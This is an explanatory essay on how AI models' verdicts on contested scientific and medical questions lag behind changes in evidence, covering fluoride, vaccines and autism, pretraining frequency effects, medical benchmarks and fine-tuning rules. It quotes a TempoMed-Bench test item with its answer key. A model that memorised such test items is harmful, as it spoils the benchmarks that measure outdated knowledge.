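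Research on fluoride remained mixed. A meta-analysis in JAMA Pediatrics in January 2025 pooled 74 studies, none from the United States, and found lower IQ at higher exposures, but it rated 52 of the studies as having a high risk of bias. In November 2025 John Robert Warren and colleagues reported that, in a large sample of American students, those who grew up with fluoride at recommended levels did slightly better on school tests. Utah and Florida had already banned fluoridation that spring.

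On 21 May 2026 a federal appeals court threw out Chen's ruling. The judges objected that he had waited for the review when both sides had asked him to decide on the first trial's evidence. In *Appeals Court Was Wrong to Throw Out Landmark Water Fluoridation Ruling*, tdefender emphasises that they did not say he had misread the science. The outlet campaigns against fluoridation, but the passage of the opinion that Broze quotes supports this point. Chen must now decide the case using only the evidence from 2020. The plaintiffs' lawyer complained that the court "has to forget everything it has learned since then", so the court is working under something like a training cutoff. The plaintiffs have asked for a rehearing.

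The EPA has fought a court order to regulate fluoride, but it has also begun to review whether its own limit is safe. Water Online's *EPA Hits Key Milestone In Expedited Review Of Fluoride* covers the agency's protocol for a new study of fluoride's toxicity, which its administrator has made a priority.

The status of the claim about fluoride and IQ now depends heavily on the dose. Many researchers accept that high exposure is associated with lower IQ, though they disagree about how good the studies are. Whether 0.7 milligrams per litre does any harm is in dispute, and the main American dental and paediatric associations still hold that it does not.

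### Vaccines and autism: an official page changes and the research does not

Until 19 November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said on its website that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. Good Morning America quoted a line from the old page saying that no vaccine ingredient was linked to autism either. On the new page, the CDC calls its former position "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that research has yet to exclude a link. ABC 17 News reported that the CDC changed the page at the direction of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist. More than 60 organisations signed a statement against the change.

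The heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" stayed but gained an asterisk. In the earlier revised version of CDC's *Autism and Vaccines*, the footnote attributed this to an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, was a Republican who had voted to confirm Kennedy after receiving assurances about the page. Readers therefore found a claim and its denial on the same page, with a political explanation for having both.

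The new text argues that the CDC had no basis for its flat denial. It quotes four federal or federally commissioned reviews, from 1991, 2012, 2014 and 2021, which had found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Researchers have studied that vaccine less than the one against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR), for which the page concedes that reviews found no association "with a high strength of evidence". But the newest of the four reviews was already four years old when the new text appeared, and it had found no new studies to add. Hardly any negative claim about health could also meet a standard that requires a link to be ruled out.

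The most recent research on the page is a large Danish study of aluminium, which some vaccines contain to strengthen the immune response. The CDC acknowledges that the study found no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders, but it singles out one result from the supplementary tables, a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium in children born between 2007 and 2018. When researchers compare many conditions in many subgroups, a few such results will turn up by chance.

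A WHO committee considered what appears to be the same Danish study and found no association between aluminium and autism. The committee's wider review covered 31 studies from 2010 to August 2025 and found no causal link between any vaccine and autism, according to CIDRAP's *WHO expert panel reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism*. The committee had reached the same conclusion in 2002, 2004 and 2012. The WHO commissioned the review as an update and published it as *Vaccines, Thimerosal and Autism Spectrum Disorder, evidence review 2010-2025* (2025).

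The page changed again in July 2026, when Cassidy's committee was considering a new CDC director. Cassidy called the edit a "sign of good faith" (Owermohle, 2026, *Vote on CDC nominee clinched with change to CDC’s website on vaccines*). The edit seems to have been small. The later version of CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* adds a footnote stating that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism, but the argument above it is the same. The page no longer explains why its heading contradicts its text.

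Specialists consider the question of whether vaccines cause autism as settled as they did before the page changed. In August, President Trump ordered a reduction in childhood vaccines and publicly blamed them for a rise in autism. CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls* reported that Kennedy's research programme had produced no evidence of a link after more than a year and was past its deadline. By late October the administration was planning to make manufacturers split some childhood shots into separate doses, while scientists continued to reject the connection with autism (Reuters' *US CDC deputy director to leave Trump administration, paper says*).

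### How often do medical verdicts change?

Medicine has the best counts of changed conclusions because reviewers return to the same questions and record their conclusions each time. They often do this in systematic reviews, in which researchers gather all the studies on a question and assess them together. Cochrane, an international network, publishes thousands of these reviews and updates some of them. Two earlier studies cited in *Facts Fade Fast* found that 20 to 30% of Cochrane reviews change their conclusions over time.

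The paper's own count is a little higher, at 512 changed verdicts among the 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed at least twice (33%). Each verdict was that the evidence supported the treatment or claim, refuted it, or was not enough to tell. One can work out how the 512 changes divide from the totals of old and new verdicts.

| Change of verdict | Questions | Share of the 1,535 |
|---|---|---|
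| From "not enough information" to supported or refuted | 237 | 15% |
| From supported or refuted to "not enough information" | 160 | 10% |
| From supported to refuted, or the reverse | 115 | 7% |

Outright reversals like the one on peanuts are therefore less than a quarter of the changes. More often, reviewers settled a question they had earlier left open. They also fairly often reopened a settled question, and a model that missed this would be overconfident even though nobody had shown the old verdict to be wrong.

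These rates apply only to questions that Cochrane chose to review again, probably often because new trials had appeared. Cochrane had never updated another 12,122 reviews. If updates would have changed none of their verdicts, the overall rate would fall from 33% to about 4%. The true rate is presumably between the two, but the data don't show where.

In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007), Kaveh Shojania and colleagues examined 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures published between 1995 and 2005, looking for the first sign that each one needed updating. A sign was quantitative if a main result gained or lost statistical significance, or if the size of an effect changed by at least half. It could also be qualitative, such as news of a harm or a caveat that would affect doctors' decisions. They found a sign for 57 of the reviews, and the median time before one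 appeared was 5.5 years. For 23 reviews it appeared within two years of publication, and for 7 it already existed when the review came out.

If signs that a review is out of date appeared at a steady rate, a median of 5.5 years would mean that about 12% of reviews acquire one each year. That fits the two-year figure well. Reviews on the heart and circulation went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of reviews on other subjects.

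A sign of this kind is much weaker than a reversal. Suppose a review estimates that a drug cuts deaths by 20%, with a margin of error from a 38% cut to a 3% increase. A further trial leaves the estimate at 20% but narrows the range to a cut of 3% to 34%. The result is now statistically significant, so it counts as a sign, although the best estimate has not changed. People confuse the two. For example, a summary in the repository CORE, also titled *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date*, gives the 5.5 years as the median time "without a change in the conclusions". Readers could take this to mean that half of medical conclusions are overturned in under six years, which the study did not test.

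Vinay Prasad and colleagues found an even higher rate in a 2013 paper that reviewed ten years of the New England Journal of Medicine. Of 363 articles that tested an established medical practice, 146, or 40%, found it no better than what it had replaced or than doing without it. But researchers tend to run such trials on practices they already doubt, so 40% is not the chance that a randomly chosen practice is wrong. We also can't infer much from any of these rates about questions outside clinical medicine, such as where a virus came from, because nobody reviews those on a schedule.

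### What should count as a change?

Which of the four cases count as changes in status depends on whether one looks for new evidence, a shift in specialist opinion, an official decision or disagreement among the public.

| | New evidence | Specialist opinion | Official decision | Public disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peanuts | 2008, then decisive in 2015 | Open from about 2008, reversed after 2015 | Old advice dropped in 2008, new advice in 2017 | Little |
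| Arsenic life | 2012 | Doubtful from the start, settled in 2012 | Retraction in 2025 | Hardly any |
| Fluoride at 0.7 mg per litre | Reviews in 2024 and 2025, neither decisive at this dose | More divided than before | Court ruling in 2024, thrown out in 2026 | Long-standing |
| Vaccines and autism | None that supports a link | No change | CDC page in 2025 | Long-standing, little change since 2022 |

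In principle, new evidence is the best criterion for a change of status, because only evidence bears directly on whether an answer is true, and it does not depend on who holds office. This criterion gives sensible dates for the changes on peanuts and arsenic and shows no change on vaccines. But new evidence arrives constantly. If 12% of good reviews show a new sign that they need updating each year, a model that treated every sign as a change of status would report major changes throughout medicine. Someone, usually a specialist, has to judge when the evidence is enough. The criterion would also miss the return of the lab leak hypothesis in 2021, when people changed how they judged the evidence they already had.

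For technical questions, specialist opinion comes closest to what "contested" means, but specialists seldom vote. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* measures their views without a survey by scoring superconductivity papers. It rated the most-cited tenth of each year's papers, 17,937 in all, from 0 to 5 on their support for nine rival explanations. About 5,400 papers supported at least one. The scores stayed broadly stable in a test on 50 papers when the researchers reworded the instructions, and varied most when they switched models.

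The method has limits for detecting recent change. The researchers chose papers by long-term citations, which new papers have not had time to collect. Paper counts also partly reflect which topics are popular. After a new family of superconducting materials is discovered, the explanations that suit it gain support because more people are working on it, not necessarily because anyone has changed their mind. The choice of specialists can also decide the result. Dentists surveyed about fluoride and IQ might well consider the question settled, while environmental epidemiologists consider it open.

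Official decisions are dated and easy to look up. They also matter in themselves, since a parent who asks when to give a baby peanut needs current guidelines more than a history of allergy research. But officials can act long after specialists do, as Science did, or for reasons unrelated to the research, as the appeals court did. If an official decision were enough to change a question's status, vaccines and autism would have become an open question on 19 November 2025, and the safety of fluoride would have changed status twice in two years because of a judge's scheduling decisions. The 2017 peanut guidelines are informative because the panel could point to a trial.

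One argument for counting public disagreement is that most people mean this by "controversial", and a model that ignores it may not understand why someone is asking. International Business Times' *Most Americans Reject Vaccine-Autism Link, New Poll Finds* (2026) reports on an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll of 1,904 Americans in August 2026. In the poll, 68% called the claim that childhood vaccines cause autism false, 13% called it true and 19% were unsure. When asked to choose between two statements, 55% sided with the American Academy of Pediatrics and 18% with the CDC's new wording. The question is somewhat contested by this measure, but it was about as contested in 2022, so even a public criterion doesn't support the idea that the CDC's new page changed its status. In November, Associated Press' *CDC director draws doubts from employees and ire from legislators* put belief in the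 link at about one in six, which is too close to 13% to show a trend.

### Judging between experts from the outside

Relying on specialists is harder when people with credentials disagree. In a 2001 paper, "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?", the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice who cannot assess the technical arguments could still have good reason to believe one expert over another. He considered five sources of help: how well each expert argues and answers objections, how many other experts agree, what third parties such as credentialing bodies think of them, what interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right before.

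Goldman was most sceptical about simply counting how many people endorse a claim. If one official endorses a claim and a second then does the same, the second endorsement is evidence only if the second official would have been less likely to give it had the claim been false. Suppose a reader thinks the claim is 50% likely to be true after the first endorsement, and the second official would agree 95% of the time if it were true and 50% of the time if it were false. The second endorsement then raises the probability to about 66%. If the second official follows orders and would agree 95% of the time either way, the probability stays at 50%, however many such officials agree.

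This is why the CDC's page deserves so little weight. The health secretary directed the change to its text, so it adds almost nothing to his own opinion, which people already knew. The 60 organisations that objected also count for less than 60 independent checks, because they rely on much the same studies and signed a single statement. But Goldman's argument does not require complete independence. Organisations with their own specialists have some ability to notice a bad study and some freedom to say so, and the studies come from research groups in several countries.

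An organization's track record is more informative when it counts only claims backed by evidence of similar quality. The American Academy of Pediatrics was wrong about peanuts in 2000, but that is weak evidence against its position on vaccines and autism. No trial supported the peanut advice, whereas the vaccine position rests on decades of studies, including several with hundreds of thousands of children. A novice can sometimes check this without understanding immunology, by looking at what kind of study each recommendation cites.

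Goldman's tests help less with fluoride. Agencies and dental associations have defended fluoridation for decades and would be embarrassed to find it harmful, while the plaintiffs and the outlets that support them have campaigned against it for nearly as long. Both sides have scientists who can answer objections. An outsider can reasonably call the question disputed but has little basis for predicting which side will win.

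Specialist opinion is the best default for deciding whether a model's view is out of date, and new evidence is a check on whether a shift in that opinion is justified. A model should report official decisions and public disagreement as facts, attributed to whoever decided or disagreed. At the end of 2026, an up-to-date answer on fluoride would say that high exposure is associated with lower IQ in many studies of uneven quality, that researchers dispute whether the level used in American drinking water does any harm, and that a court found an unreasonable risk in 2024 before an appeals court threw out the ruling on procedural grounds.

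## How does training text fix an old verdict in a model?

Training text that spans a change of verdict contains both the old verdict and the new one. Which verdict the model gives depends first on how much of the text supports each, and the basic training procedure doesn't give text more weight for being recent.

### Counting pages

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It is then penalized by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a share s of the pages about some claim describe it as "debunked" and the rest as "open". If the model gives "debunked" a probability of p and "open" a probability of 1 − p, its average penalty is −s log p − (1 − s) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p = s. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportion found in the text, regardless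 of which verdict is right or newer.

When the text comes from several periods, that proportion is a weighted average:

p(answer) = sum over periods of (the period's share of the text) × (share of that period's text giving the answer)

Suppose 9,000 pages call a claim debunked, and 1,000 pages written after opinion changed all call it open. A model that matches these frequencies would give "debunked" a probability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 90%. If a fifth of the later pages still repeated the old verdict, the probability would be 92%.

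A model's answers can favor one verdict more heavily than its training text does. Software can draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities, or it can always choose the most likely token. If it always chooses the most likely token, a verdict with 90% of the probability appears in 100% of the answers.

The old verdict can also keep its lead for a long time. If the later pages in the example appear at 250 a month, the 1,000 pages took four months to write, and the new verdict needs 36 months to catch up. If a fifth of the new pages repeat the old verdict, its lead shrinks by only 150 pages a month and lasts five years. A developer who stopped collecting text at any point in those five years would get a model that leaned towards the old verdict.

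A model can hold both the old answer and the new one, as with the height of Mount Bartle Frere in Queensland. A 2016 survey put the mountain at 1,611 metres, down from 1,622, but some government websites still give the older figure. One version of GPT-3.5 gave the new height a probability of 75% and the old one 24%. GPT-4o gave the new height more than 99%, but this fell to 32% when the prompt began with an irrelevant sentence about having $1,622 in the bank.

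The formula is a reasonable guide to a model's starting point, but it simplifies real training. Developers discard pages they consider poor and count some sources several times, and fine-tuning can later change how the model answers. A model can also do better than a tally, because some pages describe the change itself. For example, an article saying that scientists "once dismissed" a theory gives both verdicts and shows which came first.

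### What a date cue changes

Text often carries signs of when someone wrote it, such as a dateline or a mention of a recent event, and a model can learn which verdicts go with which signs. Each period's weight in the formula is then its probability given the cue, rather than its share of all the text:

p(answer, given the cue) = sum over periods of (probability of the period, given the cue) × (share of that period's text giving the answer)

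In the invented example, the odds are 9 to 1 that a random page comes from the earlier period. If the prompt contains a phrase that is ten times as common in the later pages, the odds become 9 to 10, and the probability of "open" rises from 10% to 53%. A phrase found only in the later pages would raise it to 100%.

Most questions contain no phrase that dates them. "Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?" would fit equally well on a page from 2020 or 2025. The wording may even suggest the wrong period, since a user who asks about "the lab-leak conspiracy theory" is using language that was more typical of 2020. Stating today's date in the prompt doesn't fully solve the problem, because that date is usually later than anything in the training text. The model then needs to have learned to fall back on the most recent period that text covers.

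Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, tested how much a date in the prompt can change a model's answers. They built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Meta's Llama 2 had a training cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched those that were correct in 2019. Its scores for 2021 and 2022 improved when the researchers named the target year in the prompt and added five examples with answers from that year.

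Fine-tuning worked better than prompting. It raised Llama 2's score for 2022 by up to a relative 62%, even though the questions mentioned no date. Zhao and colleagues had chosen training examples that the model could already answer correctly at least sometimes, so the training mostly taught it which of its stored answers to use. It seems Llama 2 had learned a fair amount of newer information that it didn't use by default.

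This finding may not extend to contested status. The questions concern facts that Wikipedia editors list by year, which gives a model an unusually clear link between a date and an answer, but nobody keeps a table of which theories counted as debunked in which year.

### MedChangeQA: a result close to chance

Medical reviews have publication dates, so their verdicts allow a more direct test. *Facts Fade Fast* collected the abstracts of Cochrane reviews published between 2000 and January 2024. It used GPT-4o mini to turn each abstract into a question and a verdict of "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", which produced 16,501 questions. Two annotators checked a random 100 and judged 95% of the questions and 92% of the verdicts correct. They also checked by hand all 512 questions whose verdict had changed, a set called MedChangeQA.

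Eight models then answered from parametric knowledge alone. On MedChangeQA, they gave the outdated verdict in 32.0% of answers (OLMo 2) to 40.6% (DeepSeek-V3).

Some answers look like clear cases of a stale verdict. A 2014 Cochrane review found that probiotics prevent necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease, in premature babies. The 2023 update instead called for more large trials before any change in policy. Mistral's 24B model answered "supported" and cited the 2014 review, so a reader could date its source. GPT-4o used the word "studies" in 13,493 of its 16,501 answers on the full set, but "Cochrane" in only 2.

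The overall percentages are much less convincing. A model choosing at random among the three verdicts would pick the outdated one a third of the time. On 512 questions, its rate would fall between about 29% and 37% in 95% of trials. Five of the eight models are within that range, and only DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Mistral 24B are above it.

Even those three could be favoring one answer for reasons unrelated to dates. Among the outdated verdicts, 46% are "not enough information", so a model that always gave this answer would look badly out of date even if it knew no medicine. A model that always answered "supported" would match only 30% of the outdated verdicts and 43% of the latest ones. Differences in caution between models could therefore produce the whole range of results.

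Macro recall is a fairer measure. It averages the share of questions answered correctly for each of the three verdicts, so a model that always gives the same verdict scores 33.3% against either set of verdicts. The eight models average 37.6% against the outdated verdicts and 35.1% against the latest. All but Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 score higher against the outdated verdicts. The average gap is 2.5 points, and the margin of error for a single model is about four points, so this is weak evidence that the models are biased towards old verdicts. They also did poorly on the full set, with a macro recall of 38% to 46%, although most of those verdicts had never changed.

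Training cutoffs can't explain much of the lean toward older verdicts. *Facts Fade Fast* puts every model's cutoff in 2023, and most of the latest verdicts are older than that. On the full set, the average score for every year after 2016 was lower than for any earlier year. A 2023 cutoff might explain a drop in the last year or two, but not one that starts in 2017.

The researchers suggest that older reviews appear more often in the training text. They searched for each review's title in Dolma, an open collection of about 3 trillion tokens that they describe as OLMo 2's training text. The average number of mentions fell almost steadily from older reviews to newer ones, as one would expect if people have had longer to cite and copy the older ones.

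These counts fit the mixture formula, but they don't prove that volume caused the outdated answers. A page may mention a 2006 review to say that newer evidence has replaced it, and Cochrane updates often keep their old titles. Also, OLMo 2 was the only one of the eight models whose supposed training text the researchers could search, and it gave the outdated verdict least often.

### TempoMed-Bench: a stronger test

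A test can better distinguish outdated answers from random mistakes if it also offers wrong answers that no guideline recommended. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built such a test, TempoMed-Bench, from revised clinical guidelines. They gathered 23,195 candidate articles from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers. A language model then linked guidelines by the same organisation on the same topic into 3,411 sequences.

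Where the full texts were available, a model compared the newest version with each older one and extracted recommendations that had changed substantially. A second model checked that both versions addressed exactly the same clinical decision. Each of the 721 remaining differences became a multiple-choice question, with the current advice, the superseded advice, two plausible but made-up recommendations and "I don't know" as the options.

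One question is how to assess a Korean woman for obesity when she has a body mass index of 24.2, a large waist and diabetes. The Korean obesity society's 2022 guideline required an index of at least 25, so she would not have counted as obese. Its 2024 guideline adds a measure of body fat, such as waist size, and the answer key counts her as obese. The question names the society and the year 2024, a date cue that an ordinary patient's question would lack.

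Without search tools, GPT-5 chose the current advice in 71% of cases and the superseded advice in 15%. Its remaining answers were "I don't know" or unusable. The table compares it with GPT-4.1, two small models from Meta and a small medical model from Google.

| Model | Current advice | Superseded advice | Both invented options together | Superseded advice, relative to one invented option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
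| GPT-5 | 71% | 15% | 3% | 10 times as common |
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 17% | 3% | 11 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 25% | 14% | 3.6 times |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% | 27% | 16% | 3.5 times |
| MedGemma 4B | 60% | 25% | 15% | 3.4 times |

GPT-5 picked the superseded treatment about ten times as often as either of the two wrong treatments that a language model had invented. If its mistakes came from plain ignorance, it should have picked all three about equally often. Memory may not explain the whole gap, because advice that a medical society once gave is probably more sensible than an invented treatment. Still, this is better evidence of stored, outdated verdicts than anything in MedChangeQA.

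The current advice won often even though old text tends to outweigh new, perhaps because some of it has had plenty of time to spread. A guideline counts as current if the collection has no later version, and some of these date from 2008. The wording of the options might help too. In a published example about safety checklists for radiotherapy, the current advice is by far the longest and most detailed option, and a model could favour it for that reason alone.

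Guan and colleagues also changed the year in each question so that the correct answer came from the older, superseded guidelines. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level for current advice, depending on the model. The researchers suggest that models may forget older recommendations during training. Another explanation is that models mostly ignore the year and keep choosing the same option.

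GPT-5's results suggest that it made some use of the year in the question. It chose the older advice 38% of the time when the question named the older year and 15% of the time when it named the newer one. The comparison is rough because GPT-5 also scored higher on current advice in the set of results that produced the 38% figure (80% rather than 71%). Still, the date cue seems to have partly shifted the model's answers, as the formula would predict if the model had learned the cue imperfectly.

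### Gradual decline and poor dating

When Guan and colleagues grouped the questions by the year of the current guideline, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. For guidelines older than the cutoff, this fits the idea that the amount of text matters. Advice issued a year before the cutoff has had little time to appear in textbooks, reviews and health websites, while advice from 2010 has had more than a decade.

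The lack of a sharp drop is harder to explain for guidelines issued after the cutoff, because the model can't have read them. It might sometimes predict a new recommendation from trials published earlier, or it might identify the right option from its wording. Either way, some of the 71% must come from something other than reading the guideline, and the test can't show how much.

Guan and colleagues also tested whether models can date a change in a recommendation. For topics with exactly two guideline versions, they asked whether the most recent guideline "on or before" a given year supported the old advice, and whether it supported the new advice. They repeated both questions for every year from 2000 to 2026, giving 54 answers per topic. A model that can date the change should mark the old advice as supported until the update and the new advice as supported afterwards.

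GPT-5 produced that pattern in 3.64% of topics, GPT-4.1 in 1.82%, and the other three models in none. GPT-5's answers formed no coherent pattern in 78% of topics, and in 13% it gave the latest advice for every year.

These percentages appear to come from only 55 topics, because every share reported for the five models is a multiple of 1/55 and the implied counts for each model add up to 55. GPT-5 therefore dated the change correctly in 2 of 55 topics, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 12%.

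The standard is also strict. A model with a 94% chance of getting each of the 54 answers right, with independent errors, would get all 54 right for only about 3.5% of topics. The ideal pattern also requires answers that agree with the old advice for every year before the update, apparently including years before the old guideline existed. The low score therefore shows that these models rarely give an error-free history of a recommendation, but it doesn't show that they have almost no information about when it changed.

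### Why a verdict can be older than the cutoff

Llama 2's best year and the decline in TempoMed-Bench both suggest that a model's knowledge starts to thin out well before its official cutoff. Studies of effective cutoffs have traced some of this to the training text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define a model's effective cutoff for each source as the date of the version the model matches most closely. They took about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles in monthly versions from April 2016 to April 2023 and calculated each model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, on every version. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest average perplexity.

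For Pythia and two other models trained on a collection called the Pile, the method gave a date of March 2020, the month of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. RedPajama's training text included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model best matched versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched that text and found that more than 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023.

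The old versions came in through web crawls. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that most developers use, collects whatever is online at the time of each crawl, including old copies of pages on other sites. A 2023 crawl therefore contains versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. One collection excluded Wikipedia's own site, but Cheng and colleagues still found copies of Wikipedia articles in it from other addresses.

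Removing duplicates can make a model's knowledge older. The Pile's builders deliberately included their 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. A version of Pythia trained without these repeats had an earlier effective cutoff, because older copies in the web crawls made up a larger share of the text. Using a larger model doesn't solve the problem, as the effective cutoff was the same across sizes of Pythia and across sizes of the original LLaMA.

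On New York Times articles, by contrast, the models' perplexity rose in early 2020, about when their web crawls ended. An encyclopaedia article usually has older versions in the training text, but a news article describes its own day and usually doesn't. A verdict on a disputed question is more like the encyclopaedia article, since every page that states the old verdict remains in the text and makes the model less likely to give the new one.

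This difference matters for effective cutoffs based on news events, such as those Pęzik and colleagues measured. They also looked for more than one drop in each model's scores. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and almost zero after that. The second drop fits Anthropic's declared cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first may mark the end of an early phase of training.

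That explanation may be wrong. In the results, eleven models from nine companies have their first drop on either 19 or 26 February 2023, and it seems unlikely that so many companies ended a phase of training within a week of one another. The questions may have become harder at that point, or something may have changed in the web text that all the companies collect. The dates of the later drops vary much more between models and are probably a better guide to each model's cutoff.

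Even a cutoff date that is accurate for news is probably too late for verdicts. A few pages about an election result may be enough for a model to learn it, because no older pages give a different result for the same election. When a verdict changes, the training text also contains what people wrote before the change, so a few pages giving the new verdict may not be enough.

GPT-4's original training text covered fifteen months in which the lab-leak hypothesis was dismissed and four in which it was reconsidered. If people had written about the hypothesis at a steady rate, 79% of the pages on it would come from the period of dismissal. Interest rose sharply in May 2021, so the real share was probably lower, but the old verdict could still have dominated in a model trained on up-to-date news.

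A published cutoff gives only the latest date at which a change could appear in a model's training text. The model's default verdict may be months or years older than that, and the delay will vary by question, depending on how much people wrote before and after the change.

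## How does fine-tuning decide which questions get a balanced answer?

A model that has only been pretrained might follow the question "Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?" with a news article, a quiz answer or a forum argument, because all of these follow such questions somewhere in its training text. Fine-tuning teaches the model to respond as a chatbot, and to choose between giving one definite answer and describing several positions. Developers usually write general rules for this choice and reward answers that fit them, rather than deciding question by question, so the model has to infer which questions the rules cover.

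### From a written rule to a trained habit

Developers usually start by having people or another model write good replies to a range of questions. The model being fine-tuned learns to predict those replies as it learned to predict web pages. If the replies about abortion describe several positions and the replies about the shape of the Earth give only one, the model learns both formats and something about which questions go with each.

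Ratings come next. The model writes two replies to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, which is a second model that gives any reply a score. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

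The developer then uses reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes many replies, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

The rater can itself be a language model. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model compares two replies using a written principle and its choices train the reward model. Anthropic still uses a written constitution in training to produce synthetic data and rank responses, according to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). Since early 2024 it has also rewarded Claude for replies that fit a list of written character traits. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives examples, such as avoiding partisan stances on issues "where I believe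 reasonable people can disagree".

OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec, which combines principles with short examples. Most of these show a good and a bad reply to the same difficult request. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reproduces one about a business plan for a tobacco company, where the good reply outlines the plan and the bad one first raises ethical objections. OpenAI writes the document mainly for human readers and doesn't publish its full training method, so outsiders can't tell how directly any one example affects a model.

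### How ratings can override newer text

Ratings can shift a model's verdict away from the one that is most common in its training text. In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, the ideal final probability of each reply is its starting probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Here β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting probabilities.

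Suppose 80% of raters prefer a reply that calls the lab-leak hypothesis debunked to one that calls it disputed (all the numbers are invented). The scores differ by the logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.39. If β is 0.5, fine-tuning multiplies the odds of "debunked" by 16. A model trained on plenty of recent text, most of which no longer calls the hypothesis debunked, might start with only a 30% chance of saying "debunked". After fine-tuning, the chance would be 87%.

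Raters' preferences can also bring a model up to date. Suppose a model trained on old text gives "debunked" a 90% chance, and 80% of raters working at a later date prefer "disputed". The same training cuts the chance of "debunked" to 36%. Ratings may be newer than the pretraining text; some of Llama 2's tuning data was newer by up to ten months.

Training also exaggerates raters' preferences. If 80% of raters prefer one of two replies, a model that started with even odds ends up giving that reply about 94% of the time. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) found a real example of this in "Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?", which compared models' answers to American opinion polls with the public's. One OpenAI model tuned on human feedback assigned more than 99% probability to approving of President Biden, while the public was divided.

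The calculation assumes that someone rated replies to this exact question. Raters see a tiny fraction of users' questions, so the reward model extrapolates from topics that look similar. OpenAI concedes in its account of the Model Spec that a model can give the right replies in training for unintended reasons, and then behave in unintended ways elsewhere. A model trained to dismiss several false claims about COVID-19 might have learned to check evidence, or to be dismissive whenever a question involves COVID-19 and laboratories. The two lessons would produce the same replies in 2020 and different ones after the lab-leak hypothesis gained standing.

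### Each ingredient has its own date

How a model treats a question can therefore depend on several dates besides its training cutoff. The table includes the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation and that developers can edit without retraining the model.

| Ingredient | Whose view of the question it carries | Date of that view |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | The people or the model that wrote them | The day of writing, or the writing model's effective cutoff |
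| Human ratings | The raters and those who instruct them | The day of rating, or of the instructions |
| Ratings by a model | The rating model | The rating model's effective cutoff |
| A rule that names topics | The rule's authors | The day of writing |
| A rule in general terms, such as "where experts disagree" | The model that applies it | That model's effective cutoff for the question |
| System prompt | The developer | The latest edit |

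Ratings made by a model are the easiest to misdate. If a developer uses last year's model to rate this year's replies, the ratings look new but reflect the older text that model was trained on, unless it can look things up.

A published rule on contested topics can also be newer than the model that is supposed to follow it, so readers can't assume that the model has been trained on it. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and says that training may lag behind updates. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that when OpenAI rewrote the document in October 2026, it admitted that its current models did not fully reflect the new version.

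### The rules on balance at the end of 2026

Anthropic tells Claude, in *Claude's Constitution*, to try to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". The word "empirical" means the rule also covers factual questions, such as the origin of a virus. In the same passage, Anthropic asks for factual accuracy on politically sensitive topics and neutral terms over politically loaded ones. A model that followed this advice would avoid the phrase "lab-leak conspiracy theory" even if it assigned a leak a low probability.

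OpenAI makes objectivity a default that users can override only with an explicit instruction, although a hint is enough to change the model's tone. It wants any change in factual stance to be visible. The October 2026 version keeps this rule. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the model may take a particular perspective on request but must not assume such a request from what it thinks the person wants to hear. A user who writes "surely the leak is proven by now" has not asked for a different answer. But if the user adds that the CIA changed its judgement in January 2025, that is evidence, and a model trained to resist pressure may ignore it along with the user's wishes.

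Anthropic and OpenAI also differ over who can turn off balanced treatment of controversial topics. Anthropic lets operators (businesses that build products on Claude) do this, for example to provide one-sided material for debate practice. OpenAI lets both developers and users ask for one side, but promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in its own products.

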